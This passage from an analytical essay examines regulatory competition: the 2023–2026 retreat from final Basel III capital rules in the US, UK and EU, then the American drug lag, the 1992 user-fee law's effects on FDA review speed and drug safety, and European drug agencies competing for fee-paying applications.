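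Colliander reports that Cevian sold 26 percent of its UBS shares in the third quarter and called the sale a small adjustment. Colliander also reports that UBS's share price dipped, partly on news that the bank was about to give up its fight. The full lower house was due to vote in December 2026. If it chooses a figure other than 90 percent, the bill returns to the upper house and the decision is delayed until 2027. The committee also asked the government to study another way of valuing foreign subsidiaries, which could reduce the capital UBS needs even if the figure stays at 90 percent.

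## The retreat from the final Basel III rules, 2023 to 2026

The Basel Committee agreed on the last parts of Basel III in 2017 and 2019, mainly to limit how far large banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Countries were due to start applying these rules in 2023. The United States, Britain and the European Union all missed that date, and each has since delayed or softened its version, often citing the others.

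### From a 19 percent rise to a 4.8 percent cut

Three large American banks failed in the spring of 2023. That July, regulators proposed a version of the final rules that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19 percent. According to Kress's *Basel Endgame*, fierce opposition from the banking industry effectively killed the proposal. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a milder version with a 9 percent rise, but it got no further. The new administration ordered a freeze on new regulation in January 2025. In March 2026 regulators proposed rules that would lower requirements instead.

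These percentages are changes in the requirement itself. The table applies them to an imaginary large bank that needs $100 billion of common equity.

| Plan | Change for the largest banks | What the bank would need |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | up about 19 percent | $119 billion |
| September 2024 | up 9 percent | $109 billion |
| March 2026, new rules alone | down 2.4 percent | $97.6 billion |
| March 2026, with stress-test changes | down 4.8 percent | $95.2 billion |

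The Basel part of the 2026 package would slightly raise the largest banks' capital requirements. The overall cut comes from changes to a surcharge on the biggest banks and to the stress test. The surcharge is extra capital that the eight biggest American banks must hold because they are so large and interconnected, and shrinking it would lower their requirements by 3.8 percent, or $33 billion. The Federal Reserve uses the stress test to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and sets part of the bank's requirement accordingly. The changes to the test would lower the projected losses.

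Regulators had also just relaxed a leverage ratio for the biggest banks. Including that change, those banks' requirement for top-tier capital falls by 6 percent, or $60 billion. Staff estimated the reduction for the whole banking system at $117 billion, a little under 6 percent of the capital banks hold, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026).

### The floor under banks' own models

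Market risk is the risk that a bank loses money when the prices of the bonds, shares and derivatives it trades move. Basel III lets a bank calculate the capital it must hold against this risk with either standardized formulas from regulators or its own approved model. As with loans under Basel II, a model that understates the risk lowers the capital requirement.

The output floor limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank adds up its risk-weighted assets twice, once with those models and once with only the standardized formulas. The total that sets its capital requirement cannot be less than 72.5 percent of the standardized total.

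Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets under the standardized formulas are 400 for loans and 600 for trading positions. The total is 1,000, so the Basel floor, at 72.5 percent, is 725. The American proposal has no floor and caps the trading figure at the standardized result, here 600.

| Trading figure from the bank's own model | Total under Basel III | Total under the American proposal |
|---|---|---|
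| 200 | 725 | 600 |
| 500 | 900 | 900 |
| 800 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

With an 8 percent requirement, the bank in the top row needs capital of 58 under Basel III and 48 under the American proposal. In the bottom row, where its model estimates more risk than the formulas do, it needs 96 under Basel III and 80 under the proposal. Under the proposal, the bank's model can therefore lower its requirement without limit but can't raise it above the standardized figure.

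The floor would have affected few American banks. The proposal bars banks from using their own models for loans, so a floor would matter mainly for trading, and only at banks that trade a lot. If trading made up 100 of the 1,000 in the example, the total would stay above 725 even if the bank's own model cut that 100 to zero.

The floor also protects other countries because it limits how much a government can help its own banks by approving optimistic risk models. Foreigners can check the floor by reading the published rule. Without it, countries can go back to competing through lenient supervision, as the economic models predicted.

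### The dispute inside the Federal Reserve

Barr, still a member of the Federal Reserve's board, voted against all three parts of the package. In his written dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counted more than 20 significant points on which the American version was weaker than Basel III. He conceded that each might be defensible by itself, but feared that together they "could trigger a 'race to the bottom' on standards", and that dropping the floor, in particular, would encourage other countries to do the same.

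The proposal would also extend a lower capital charge to all securitizations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. Basel III reserves that charge for simple and transparent ones. The proposal would also reduce the Basel III penalty for modeling risks on which a bank has little price data. Barr added that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by over 30 percent, so enforcement was likely to weaken along with the rules.

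Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, led the drafting of the package. A week before the vote, she argued in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (Bowman, 2026) that excessive requirements make loans scarcer and push lending, especially mortgages, toward firms outside bank regulation. She also said that Basel III and the stress test both required capital for the same trading and operational risks.

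Bowman's most convincing example is the surcharge. It depends partly on a bank's size in dollars, so it rises with inflation and economic growth even if the bank keeps the same share of the economy. The Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to review the formula regularly but had never completed a review. Governor Christopher Waller pointed out that the largest bank in the world in 1930 had $6 billion in assets, about the size of a community bank today.

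Barr agreed with some of the changes to the surcharge but thought the cut went much too far. Part of the surcharge reflects how much a bank relies on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which can disappear overnight. The Federal Reserve meant this part to make up 20 percent of a bank's score, but it now makes up about 30 percent, and Bowman proposed returning it to 20. Barr thought the increase meant that banks were relying on risky borrowing more than the Federal Reserve had expected, and he did not see that as a reason to lower their surcharge.

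Both sides had figures to support their position. This borrowing rose from about 30 to 40 percent of the banks' risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024, but stayed at around 20 percent of their total assets. Staff preferred to measure it against total assets because banks had bought a lot of low-risk assets since the pandemic, which made risk-weighted assets a poor basis for comparison.

The two sides also disagreed about trading. Barr calculated that the market-risk and stress-test changes together would lower the largest banks' requirements by 5.8 percent. Staff gave a similar figure for market risk alone, but said requirements for trading activity as a whole would rise moderately once they included new charges for derivatives and for operational risks such as fraud and system failures.

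Federal Reserve staff also said the American version would still be stricter overall than Basel III. That is compatible with Barr's count of weaker points, because staff weighed those against the points where the American version is stricter, especially its ban on banks using their own models for loans. The Basel Committee's reviewers would not offset weaker points this way, since they ignore anything stricter than the standard. Bowman told the board that if the committee demanded "blind adherence", the United States might have reason to question its participation.

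Staff expected the changes to raise the chance of bank failures and crises by "an immaterial amount". They also said requirements would stay at least as strict as before the pandemic and within the range that researchers consider optimal. That range is not very reassuring, because researchers' estimates of the best level vary far too widely to settle the question, according to Kress, who favors higher requirements. Kress also reports that the eight biggest banks' leverage ratio fell from 9 percent in 2016 to about 7 percent in 2023, while large banks' risk-weighted ratios did not fall, which suggests that banks were learning to exploit the risk weights.

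### Why the United States retreated

Opponents of the 2023 proposal repeatedly warned that it would drive financial business abroad. Buchholz, Loeffler and Sigel (2025), in *Do capital requirements and their international differences affect banks' profitability?*, write that both American and European legislators cited international competitiveness when they scaled back planned increases in capital requirements. They also found that the lobbies contradict each other. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the chief executives of the eight largest American banks, complains that European banks face lower requirements than American banks, while Eurofi, a European lobby group, complains that they face higher ones.

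The details of the 2026 package nevertheless point mainly to domestic causes. If regulators had been trying to help American banks against foreign rivals, the banks facing the most foreign competition should have gained the most. The proposals would lower capital requirements by 4.8 percent for the largest banks and 5.2 percent for other large banks, counting the stress test. Requirements would fall by 7.8 percent for banks with less than $100 billion in assets, most of which rarely compete with foreign banks.

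The ban on banks using their own models for loans is also hard to explain as a response to foreign competition. Bowman called it the proposal's most significant departure from Basel III and said it would leave American banks with higher charges than their international peers. When she argued for the package, she mentioned briefly that excessive requirements can harm banks' competitiveness, but gave far more attention to domestic credit and to lending outside the banking system. Governor Lisa Cook argued for completing Basel III because American participation in setting standards helps American banks compete on equal terms.

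The timing helps separate the effect of lobbying from that of the change of administration. The planned increase fell from 19 to 9 percent after an industry campaign, while Barr was still in charge, so new appointees cannot explain that part of the retreat. Lobbying probably explains it, although Barr may also have accepted some of the criticism on its merits. The shift from a 9 percent rise to a cut came after January 2025. Banks had complained about foreign rivals both before and after that date, but the agencies' leadership had changed.

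Lobbying continued under the new administration. In December 2025 a coalition of business groups asked for capital rules that would support lending, investment and "U.S. competitiveness", according to The Real Estate Roundtable's *Regulators Signal Capital Relief as House Hearing Sharpens Focus on Bank Requirements* (2025). Later that month nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the regulators. Their letter raised domestic concerns, asking for rules that protect safety without unnecessarily restricting credit or harming growth, according to the committee's summary, *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025).

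### Britain and the European Union respond

In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version of the rules by a year, to January 2027, because it was unclear what the United States would do. In July it proposed delaying the rules on banks' own market-risk models until 2028.

In 2023 Parliament gave the Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, a secondary objective of supporting Britain's international competitiveness and economic growth. Safety still comes first, and the Authority must pursue the new objective in line with international standards. Before 2008 ministers had pressed for light-touch supervision mainly through speeches, but competitiveness was now a legal objective. The Authority cited it, along with the uncertainty in the United States, when it announced the delay.

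The objective is tied to international standards, which may help explain why its effects have appeared in the timing of rules. A supervisor that must keep to Basel III can't easily cut the required level of capital, but it can postpone a rule that other countries have also postponed. The clearest British cut of the period was the Bank's one-point reduction in its capital benchmark in December 2025. A different committee made that cut after a wider review, so it is weak evidence of what the new objective does.

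The European Union wrote a concern about foreign competition into law. It began applying most of the final rules in January 2025, but the law allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to postpone the market-risk part for up to two years, or soften it temporarily, if other countries' rules differ significantly. The Commission has postponed the start of that part twice, from January 2025 to January 2026 and then to January 2027.

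Kress reports that European and British authorities both cited American inaction when they delayed. At that point the United States had failed to adopt a stricter rule but had not adopted a weaker one. The delays fit the bottom row of the earlier table, where governments loosen their rules when they doubt their rival. The European delays are therefore the best evidence in the banking cases that a belief about a rival can weaken a rule before the rival has changed anything.

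European banks were also lobbying for relief, so the American delay was not the only pressure on the Commission. But the Commission postponed the market-risk rules, where Europeans expected the largest gap with the United States, and let the rest of the package take effect. If it had only been giving in to the banks, it would have had less reason to single out those rules.

After March 2026 the Commission moved from delaying the rules toward changing them permanently. In May, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would start work later in the year on new market-risk rules "to ensure level playing field with US". FRTB is the industry's name for the market-risk part of Basel III. In November, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the European Banking Authority, which drafts detailed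 bank rules for the EU, aimed to advise on future revisions before the end of the year. UBS has used the American changes to argue against the Swiss government's plans.

Not every European authority wanted to lower capital requirements along with the United States. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, proposed in December 2025 to merge several layers of capital requirements but keep banks as resilient as before. According to Kress, some European lawmakers have suggested penalizing American banks if the United States does not adopt the Basel reforms. The United States and Britain made a similar threat against Japanese banks in 1987, and it worked, but European governments depend more on the American market than the United States depended on the Japanese market.

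### Did strict rules hurt banks?

Both lobbies assume that higher capital requirements reduce a bank's profits and so weaken it against foreign rivals. Buchholz and colleagues, three economists at Germany's central bank writing in a personal capacity, tested this with data on 147 American and 102 European banks from mid-2019 to mid-2024. Each had average assets of at least 10 billion, and together they held more than 85 percent of bank assets in each region.

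The researchers calculated each bank's common equity requirement in each quarter as a percentage of its total assets. This let them compare American banks, which face tougher leverage ratios, with European banks, which generally face higher risk-weighted requirements. They then tested whether banks earned lower profits relative to their assets when their requirements were higher. Their strictest comparisons controlled for fixed differences between banks and for anything that affected all of a country's banks in the same quarter, such as a change in interest rates.

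They found no evidence that higher requirements reduced profits. In most comparisons the link was slightly positive but too weak to distinguish from zero. Among 24 large German banks it was positive and somewhat stronger. One alternative method gave a sizable negative estimate for European banks, but that was not statistically reliable either.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because the study measured profit as a share of total assets, after interest payments. A bank that replaces borrowing at 4 percent with its owners' money saves that interest, so its profit relative to assets rises. But its owners have more money invested, so their percentage return may fall. The study is good evidence that banks stayed profitable under strict rules. It is weaker evidence on whether their shareholders did as well as they would have under lax rules, which is what UBS and other banks complain about.

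American banks had more capital than European banks and earned more on their assets.

| Average, mid-2019 to mid-2024 | American banks | European banks |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity required, percent of total assets | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Common equity, percent of total assets | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| Yearly profit, percent of total assets | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Risk-weighted assets, percent of total assets | 70 | 37 |

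The American banks' higher profits may also reflect greater risk, since the last row shows that their assets carried much higher risk weights, and riskier loans pay more interest. Dividing average profit by average common equity also reverses the ranking, giving roughly 9 percent for the American banks and 11 percent for the European ones. That calculation is crude, and the sample includes many medium-sized banks. Kress reports that large American banks have had a well higher return on equity than large European banks since at least 2015, despite their higher requirements. American banks have clearly not struggled under stricter rules, but these averages cannot show that the rules made them more profitable.

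The other half of the study gives some support to the complaint about uneven rules. A German bank that lends to American companies through a branch or from abroad follows its home country's requirements, as foreign branches in Britain did before 2008. Among the 24 large German banks, those with more business in the United States earned more when American requirements were further above German ones. For a bank with 7 percent of its lending there, each extra percentage point of difference was associated with a return on assets 0.16 percentage points higher, more than a third of these banks' average return.

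But the researchers found no such effect for European banks in general, or for American banks doing business in Europe. The German result also rests on only 24 banks, in a period that included a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. And it shows that some German banks gained, not that American banks lost a noticeable amount of business to them.

Buchholz and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how cutting Germany's capital requirements by one percentage point would affect its large banks' profits. If the United States left its requirements unchanged, only the few banks with more than 16 percent of their lending there would clearly gain. If the United States made the same cut, the estimated effect on profits would be negative for all the large German banks, including those few. The calculation assumes that banks would keep the same cushion above their requirements, and it leaves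 out the cost of any extra bank failures.

### The position in December 2026

Part of the American cut became final on September 30, 2026, when the Federal Reserve approved its stress-test changes by 6 votes to 1. The Fed will average each bank's results over two years and ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and models (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

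The Basel and surcharge rules are still proposals. On December 1, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to complete them shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the final version will restore the output floor, and the Commission does not yet have a settled American rule to match. In June, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes* (Wolak, 2026) reported that banking and housing groups had asked for the rules to start no earlier than 2028, five years after the date the Basel Committee had set.

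## The American drug lag and the 1992 user-fee law

A lenient regulator at home gives a foreign drug company no advantage in the American market, but critics of the FDA still compared it unfavorably with foreign regulators. From the early 1970s they complained of a drug lag, pointing to medicines that British patients could get years before Americans. By the late 1990s the United States was often the first country to approve a new drug. The comparison with Europe contributed to that change, though probably less than American patients and drug companies did.

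### The 1962 law and the lag behind Britain

Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled the application, kept asking for better safety data until reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe. Congress then passed a much stricter drug law in 1962. Before that, an application succeeded automatically unless the FDA rejected it. *Deadly Overcaution*, a critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how the new law kept a drug off the market until the FDA had found it safe and effective. The law also required companies to get the agency's clearance before testing a drug in people.

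In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. This count gives useless and vital drugs equal weight, so critics also pointed to particular treatments. According to a 1979 article on the Cato Institute's website, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

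Wardell extended the comparison to 1976 in *The drug lag revisited* (1978). A later update, *The drug lag*, covered 1977 to 1987 and put Britain ahead by 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 3.2 years for heart drugs, but only 0.8 years for drugs for infections. Wardell conceded that the British had suffered more harm from side effects, as one would expect where more new drugs went on sale.

The FDA's caution had domestic causes. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, explain that the public blames regulators for approving a harmful drug, but few people notice the damage from delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, said Congress had held so many hearings to criticize approvals that "we aren't able to count them", according to Econlib. By the late 1980s, the FDA's review alone took an average of 2.6 years.

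The lag also raised fears of losing industry to other countries. American law at the time barred companies from exporting drugs the FDA had not approved, so a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe during a long American review had to make it abroad. Economists warned in the 1970s that the United States was losing its lead in drug research and production.

### AIDS campaigns and the user-fee law

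In the 1980s AIDS patients began to campaign for faster access to experimental drugs. In October 1988 protesters blockaded the FDA's headquarters, and some patients imported unapproved medicines from Mexico and Japan. The agency reviewed AIDS drugs ahead of others and in 1988 created a shorter testing process for drugs against life-threatening diseases that had no good treatment. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as how long a tumor takes to start growing again, in place of evidence that patients live longer. The FDA can require further trials after sales begin.

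These programs covered few diseases, but the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 created pressure to review all new drugs faster. Companies pay the FDA a fee with most applications, and under the original law they also paid yearly fees for their factories and products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the agency could spend the money only on reviewing drugs, and the fees had to add to the funding Congress already provided.

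In return, the FDA agreed to finish reviewing 90 percent of priority applications within six months. Priority applications are for drugs that the agency expects to be a significant advance. The deadline for other applications was twelve months, which the 1997 renewal shortened to ten. The agency can meet a deadline by either approving or refusing a drug.

The fees paid mainly for staff. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the number of drug reviewers rose from about 1,300 in 1993 to 2,300 in 2001. In 2001, fees covered nearly half the cost of reviews. Median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

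Review times were already falling before the act passed, so it accounts for only part of the improvement. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attributed about two-thirds of the fall between 1992 and 2002 to the act, mostly in its first five years. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that the amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. They also found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. That rate cannot hold at every staffing level, since 1,000 extra staff would then have cut 33 months from a process that took 27.

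If Carpenter and colleagues are right, Congress could have sped up drug reviews about as much with tax money. It chose fees, which gave the industry a say in how the agency worked. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates new deadlines and fees with drug companies. Congress last renewed it in 2022, and the fee for a full application now exceeds $4 million. David Kessler, who ran the FDA when the act passed, told the watchdog group POGO that the fees had, on balance, made the agency stronger, but warned that "subtle biases and effects could creep into the system".

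The FDA sped up drug review partly by drawing resources from its other work. The agency had about as many staff in 2001 as in 1992, but drug review had gained roughly 1,000 people and the other programs had lost roughly 1,000. GAO reported that inspections of medical device makers had fallen, so enforcement weakened in a part of the agency that had nothing to do with the drug lag. The drug reviewers were under strain too. Between 1998 and 2000, about 10.5 percent of the FDA's medical officers left each year, compared with 4.7 percent at the National Institutes of Health. Reviewers of biological drugs, which come from living sources, spent about 12 days a year on training, while the agency recommended 20.

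### How much of the pressure was foreign

Comparison with Britain alone did little to change the FDA. The average lag was 1.9 years between 1978 and 1982 and the same between 1983 and 1987, more than a decade after Wardell's first study. The big changes came after AIDS patients had organized and the industry had become willing to pay user fees.

AIDS patients had little reason to envy Europeans, because no country had a very effective treatment. They complained that the FDA limited how much risk a dying person could choose to take. They did look abroad for drugs and import some, but they would have wanted faster American approval even if Britain had approved drugs more slowly than the United States.

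Drug companies also had enough reason at home to want faster approvals. Grabowski and Wang cite research suggesting that a one-year delay in approval raises the cost of developing a drug by 9 to 10 percent, including the cost of having money tied up. European companies faced the same delays on their American sales, so a faster FDA gave American companies no particular advantage over them. The worry about factories moving abroad was closer to banks' complaints about foreign competition, but Congress had already relaxed the export ban in 1986.

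The foreign comparison mattered mainly as evidence. Nobody can identify the patients who died because a drug was still under review, but domestic campaigners could use Wardell's figures on drugs sold in Britain and not in the United States to show the harm. Most of the pressure was probably domestic, and the British example made it harder to dismiss.

### The United States overtakes Europe

GAO reported that the United States was the first market for 49 percent of the new drugs it approved from 1996 to 1998. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and other researchers at Yale compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 at the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada. HMP Global Learning Network reported that their sample included 225 new medicines approved by the FDA, 186 by the EMA and 99 by Health Canada.

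| | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to complete the first review | 303 days | 366 days |
| Median total review time | 322 days | 366 days |
| Approved after a single round of review | 62 percent | 96 percent |

The review times come from BioCentury's *Study shows FDA faster at reviews than EMA, Health Canada*, which also reports that 64 percent of the medicines approved in both the United States and Europe got American approval first. MM+M (2012) gives the figures for single review rounds. The FDA was faster even though it sent more than a third of the successful applications back for another round.

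The comparison probably makes the FDA look somewhat faster than it was. Gaffney (2012), in *Researchers*, reports that critics objected to its use of the agency's own review clock, which leaves out some of the time a drug takes to reach approval. That omission matters more for an agency that often asks for a second round of review. Which country approves a drug first also depends on where the company applies first, and the United States is the most lucrative drug market. The 64 percent figure therefore reflects more than regulators' speed, but it does show that American patients were usually no longer waiting for drugs that Europeans already had.

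Complaints about the drug lag continued after the lag had ended. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reviews New Drug Applications Faster than European, Canadian Regulators* (2012) quotes Ross as saying that the results contradicted recent claims that slow reviews put American companies and patients "at a disadvantage". The perceived competitive disadvantage had little measurable basis. The study appeared in May 2012, and in July Congress renewed the user fees and created another fast track, for "breakthrough" therapies. Cancer patients' groups had campaigned for the new track, so the mistaken belief about Europe may not have been the reason for it.

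### Withdrawals and warnings after faster review

Faster reviews could make approved drugs more or less safe. Deadlines might cause reviewers to miss problems, but hiring more reviewers might help the agency catch them. Even the largest trials usually enroll a few thousand people, and Grabowski and Wang point out that trials of that size normally cannot detect a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, however long the FDA spends on the results.

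GAO counted how many new drugs later left the market for safety reasons, grouped by the year in which the FDA approved them.

| Approved in | New drugs | Later withdrawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.4 percent |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 2.0 percent |
| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.6 percent |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.3 percent |

The high figure in the last row comes mostly from one year, since five of its seven withdrawn drugs were approved in 1997. The withdrawal rate was 3.1 percent for drugs approved in the eight years before the act and 3.5 percent for those approved in the eight years after it. At the old rate, eight of the later drugs would have been withdrawn instead of nine. The FDA objected that there was no real increase, and these numbers give that objection some support. A 2005 paper by Berndt and colleagues also found that the share of drugs withdrawn had not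 changed.

But GAO's count stopped too early to settle the matter, because drugs approved in 2000 had been on sale for only a year or two. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

Withdrawals are also a crude measure of danger. Rezulin, a diabetes drug, caused deaths from liver failure, but it stayed on sale until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. Seldane, an allergy drug, harmed people who took it with medicines its label warned against.

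In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline. If reviewers had rushed to finish, those drugs should have had more safety problems later. The researchers checked whether the drugs had left the market or received a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but replied that the agency's own records had missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original rates of safety problems as 14 percent for drugs approved just before a deadline and 3 percent for the others. The corrected rates it gives are 15 percent (about 13 of 88 drugs) and 5 percent (about 11 of 226). Chance alone would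 rarely produce a gap that large.

The corrected result still does not show that hurrying caused the harm. Reviewers can approve easy drugs early and may argue over doubtful ones until time runs out, so the last-minute drugs may have been riskier to begin with. Public Citizen, a consumer group, offers some evidence that reviewers felt overruled. In a 1998 survey described in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees* (Lurie, 2002), FDA doctors said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved in the previous three years. Without a similar survey from before 1992, it is unclear whether such disagreements had become more common.

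*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) covered a much longer period, following drugs for up to sixteen years after approval. Of every 100 drugs approved after the act, 26.7 received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The researchers said they could not establish causality. The FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings, and since 2007 it has been able to order label changes. Withdrawals are harder to explain by these changes. One of the researchers, writing for the physicians' group PNHP, listed eight withdrawn drugs, including three antibiotics and an appetite suppressant, and judged that none was arguably a breakthrough. Patients would have gained little from faster access to such drugs.

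### Why the studies disagree

Grabowski and Wang used a measure with far more data, the voluntary reports that doctors and pharmacists send the FDA when they suspect a drug caused a bad reaction. For 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002, they counted the serious reports, such as those involving death or a hospital stay, in each drug's launch year and the two years after it. The average drug had 60 such reports a year. Grabowski and Wang then estimated how the count varied with review time, after allowing for sales, patients' age and sex, the type of drug, and how long it had been on sale abroad.

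Review time made no detectable difference in most of Grabowski and Wang's comparisons, but novelty did. A priority drug drew 57 more reports of serious adverse reactions a year than an otherwise similar standard one. A drug sold abroad for a year before its American launch drew about 20 fewer than one launched first in the United States. That reduction is a third of the average, though Grabowski and Wang call it modest.

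Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, found a similar pattern among drugs approved between 1990 and 2004. Drugs sold abroad for longer before American approval had fewer safety problems after it. While the United States lagged, its regulators could learn from side effects in other countries, as they had with thalidomide, but Americans lost that protection when the lag closed.

This helps explain why Grabowski and Wang found no harm from faster reviews, although Olson's earlier study of drugs approved between 1990 and 1995 had found some. Suppose fast reviews harm patients by making the United States the first country to sell a drug, before unexpected side effects have appeared abroad. A comparison between drugs with equal time on foreign markets will then show no effect from review time, because it holds constant the source of the harm. Grabowski and Wang think their additional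 variables, including time on foreign markets, account for most of the disagreement with Olson.

The FDA may also take longer to review drugs that worry it. If dangerous drugs get slow reviews, a simple comparison will make slow reviews look more dangerous than fast ones, which could hide real harm from faster reviews. Grabowski and Wang found a hint of this in the reports of deaths, but it disappeared when they removed a few unusual drugs.

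The evidence therefore suggests that the act did not make approved drugs much more dangerous on average. The evidence is weaker on whether deadlines led to bad decisions about a minority of difficult drugs, and Carpenter's corrected figures are the best available on that question. Some harm probably came from Americans taking new drugs first, and that harm would have occurred even if every review had been perfect.

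### What patients gained

Even a real loss of safety could be worth accepting if people gained enough from faster approval. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated how much patients and companies gained from having drugs on sale sooner. Converting the total into years of life, they concluded that the act had saved well over 100,000, and perhaps as many as 310,000. To get an upper limit on the harm, they attributed to the act all the harm from drugs submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years of life lost.

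These figures favor the act, but the two estimates are not equally reliable. The gain is estimated largely from what people and insurers paid for the drugs, and people can pay a lot for a drug that adds little to their health. The loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with a new warning. If the true loss were twice the upper limit, the act's gains would probably still exceed its losses, though not by much at the low end of the estimated gains.

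### Faster reviews and weaker evidence

All these studies concern how quickly the FDA reviews an application, and an agency can review quickly without accepting weaker evidence. Even a drug that gets accelerated approval can have a slow review. Mifeprex, the abortion pill, got accelerated approval in 2000 after 54 months because political controversy delayed it.

The standard of evidence has fallen as well. The FDA had traditionally expected two convincing trials, but the 1997 law that renewed the user fees let it accept one trial with supporting evidence. The Yale group that compared review times also found that about four in five approvals between 1995 and 1997 rested on at least two pivotal trials (the main trials behind an approval), compared with about half between 2015 and 2017. In another study, the group found that more than a third of the uses approved from 2005 to 2012 rested on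 a single pivotal trial and that nearly half relied only on surrogate endpoints.

This is a loosening of the rule itself, but fear of foreign regulators explains it poorly, because most of it came after the United States had caught up with Europe. More new drugs now treat cancers and rare diseases, for which two large trials can be slow or impossible to run, and patients with those diseases have pressed for access much as AIDS patients did. Some of the loosening may therefore be a sensible response to a change in the kinds of new drugs.

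That defense depends on companies completing the later trials meant to check early approvals. Pharmamkting's *FDA's Expedited Approval of Drugs is Based on Trials of 104 Patients* (2013) summarizes a study by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg, which found that companies had tested drugs in expedited review on 104 patients, compared with 580 for other drugs. Many of the follow-up studies the FDA had required were still unfinished after four years.

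Mylotarg, a leukemia drug, shows what can go wrong in the meantime. The FDA approved it in 2000 on the basis of surrogate endpoints, after a seven-month review. According to *Trends in utilization of FDA expedited drug development and approval programs, 1987-2014*, later studies found that it did not work and that patients who took it were more likely to die. It left the market in 2010, and the FDA approved it again in 2017 at a lower dose.

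## European drug agencies that competed for applications

From 1995, a drug company in the European Union could often choose which country's agency would review its drug, and it paid that agency a fee. An American drug company cannot choose a more lenient regulator than the FDA for its American sales. The economic models suggest that drug rules should weaken most easily when companies choose and pay their regulator, so the European system is the most direct test among the drug cases.

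### How a company chose its regulator

Since 1965, European law had required member states to approve medicines before sale. Governments gradually made their written standards nearly identical, but national agencies still refused to accept one another's decisions. Feick (2005), in *Learning and interest accommodation in policy and institutional change*, explains that by the late 1980s the European Commission and several governments worried that this fragmented market was weakening European drug companies against American ones. Fear of foreign competition therefore helped create the new system, which governments agreed on in 1993.

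A company could apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which opened in 1995. Two members of its scientific committee, from different national agencies, led each review, and the whole committee then gave an opinion. The European Commission's approval was valid in every member state. Companies had to use this central route for biotechnology drugs and could use it for other innovative ones.

A company that did not use the central route could choose one national agency, called the reference agency, to do the main review, then ask other countries of its choice to recognize the result. After 1997, companies could get a new drug approved in more than one member state only through this process, called mutual recognition, or the central route. Between 1995 and 2003, companies filed 2,883 applications under mutual recognition and 409 under the central route. Mutual recognition also covered generic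 copies of older drugs, so these totals do not show which route companies used for their newest products.

Drug approval was still a market-access rule for the EU as a whole, but within the EU it had come to resemble American bank supervision, where Countrywide could change its regulator while keeping the same customers.

### What the agencies stood to gain

Britain's drug regulator used to cover about 60 percent of its running costs with company fees and the rest with taxpayers' money. In 1989 the government replaced it with the Medicines Control Agency, which was funded entirely by fees (Davis and Abraham, *The Political Economy of ‘Innovative’ Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, 2013). Losing a fifth of fee income would have cut the old regulator's budget by about 12 percent and the new agency's by 20 percent.

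A reference agency also gained work for its experts, and other countries had to accept or dispute its assessment. National agencies had reason to worry about their survival if reviews moved elsewhere. They competed to lead reviews under the central route too, because the EMA gave the lead agencies part of its fees.

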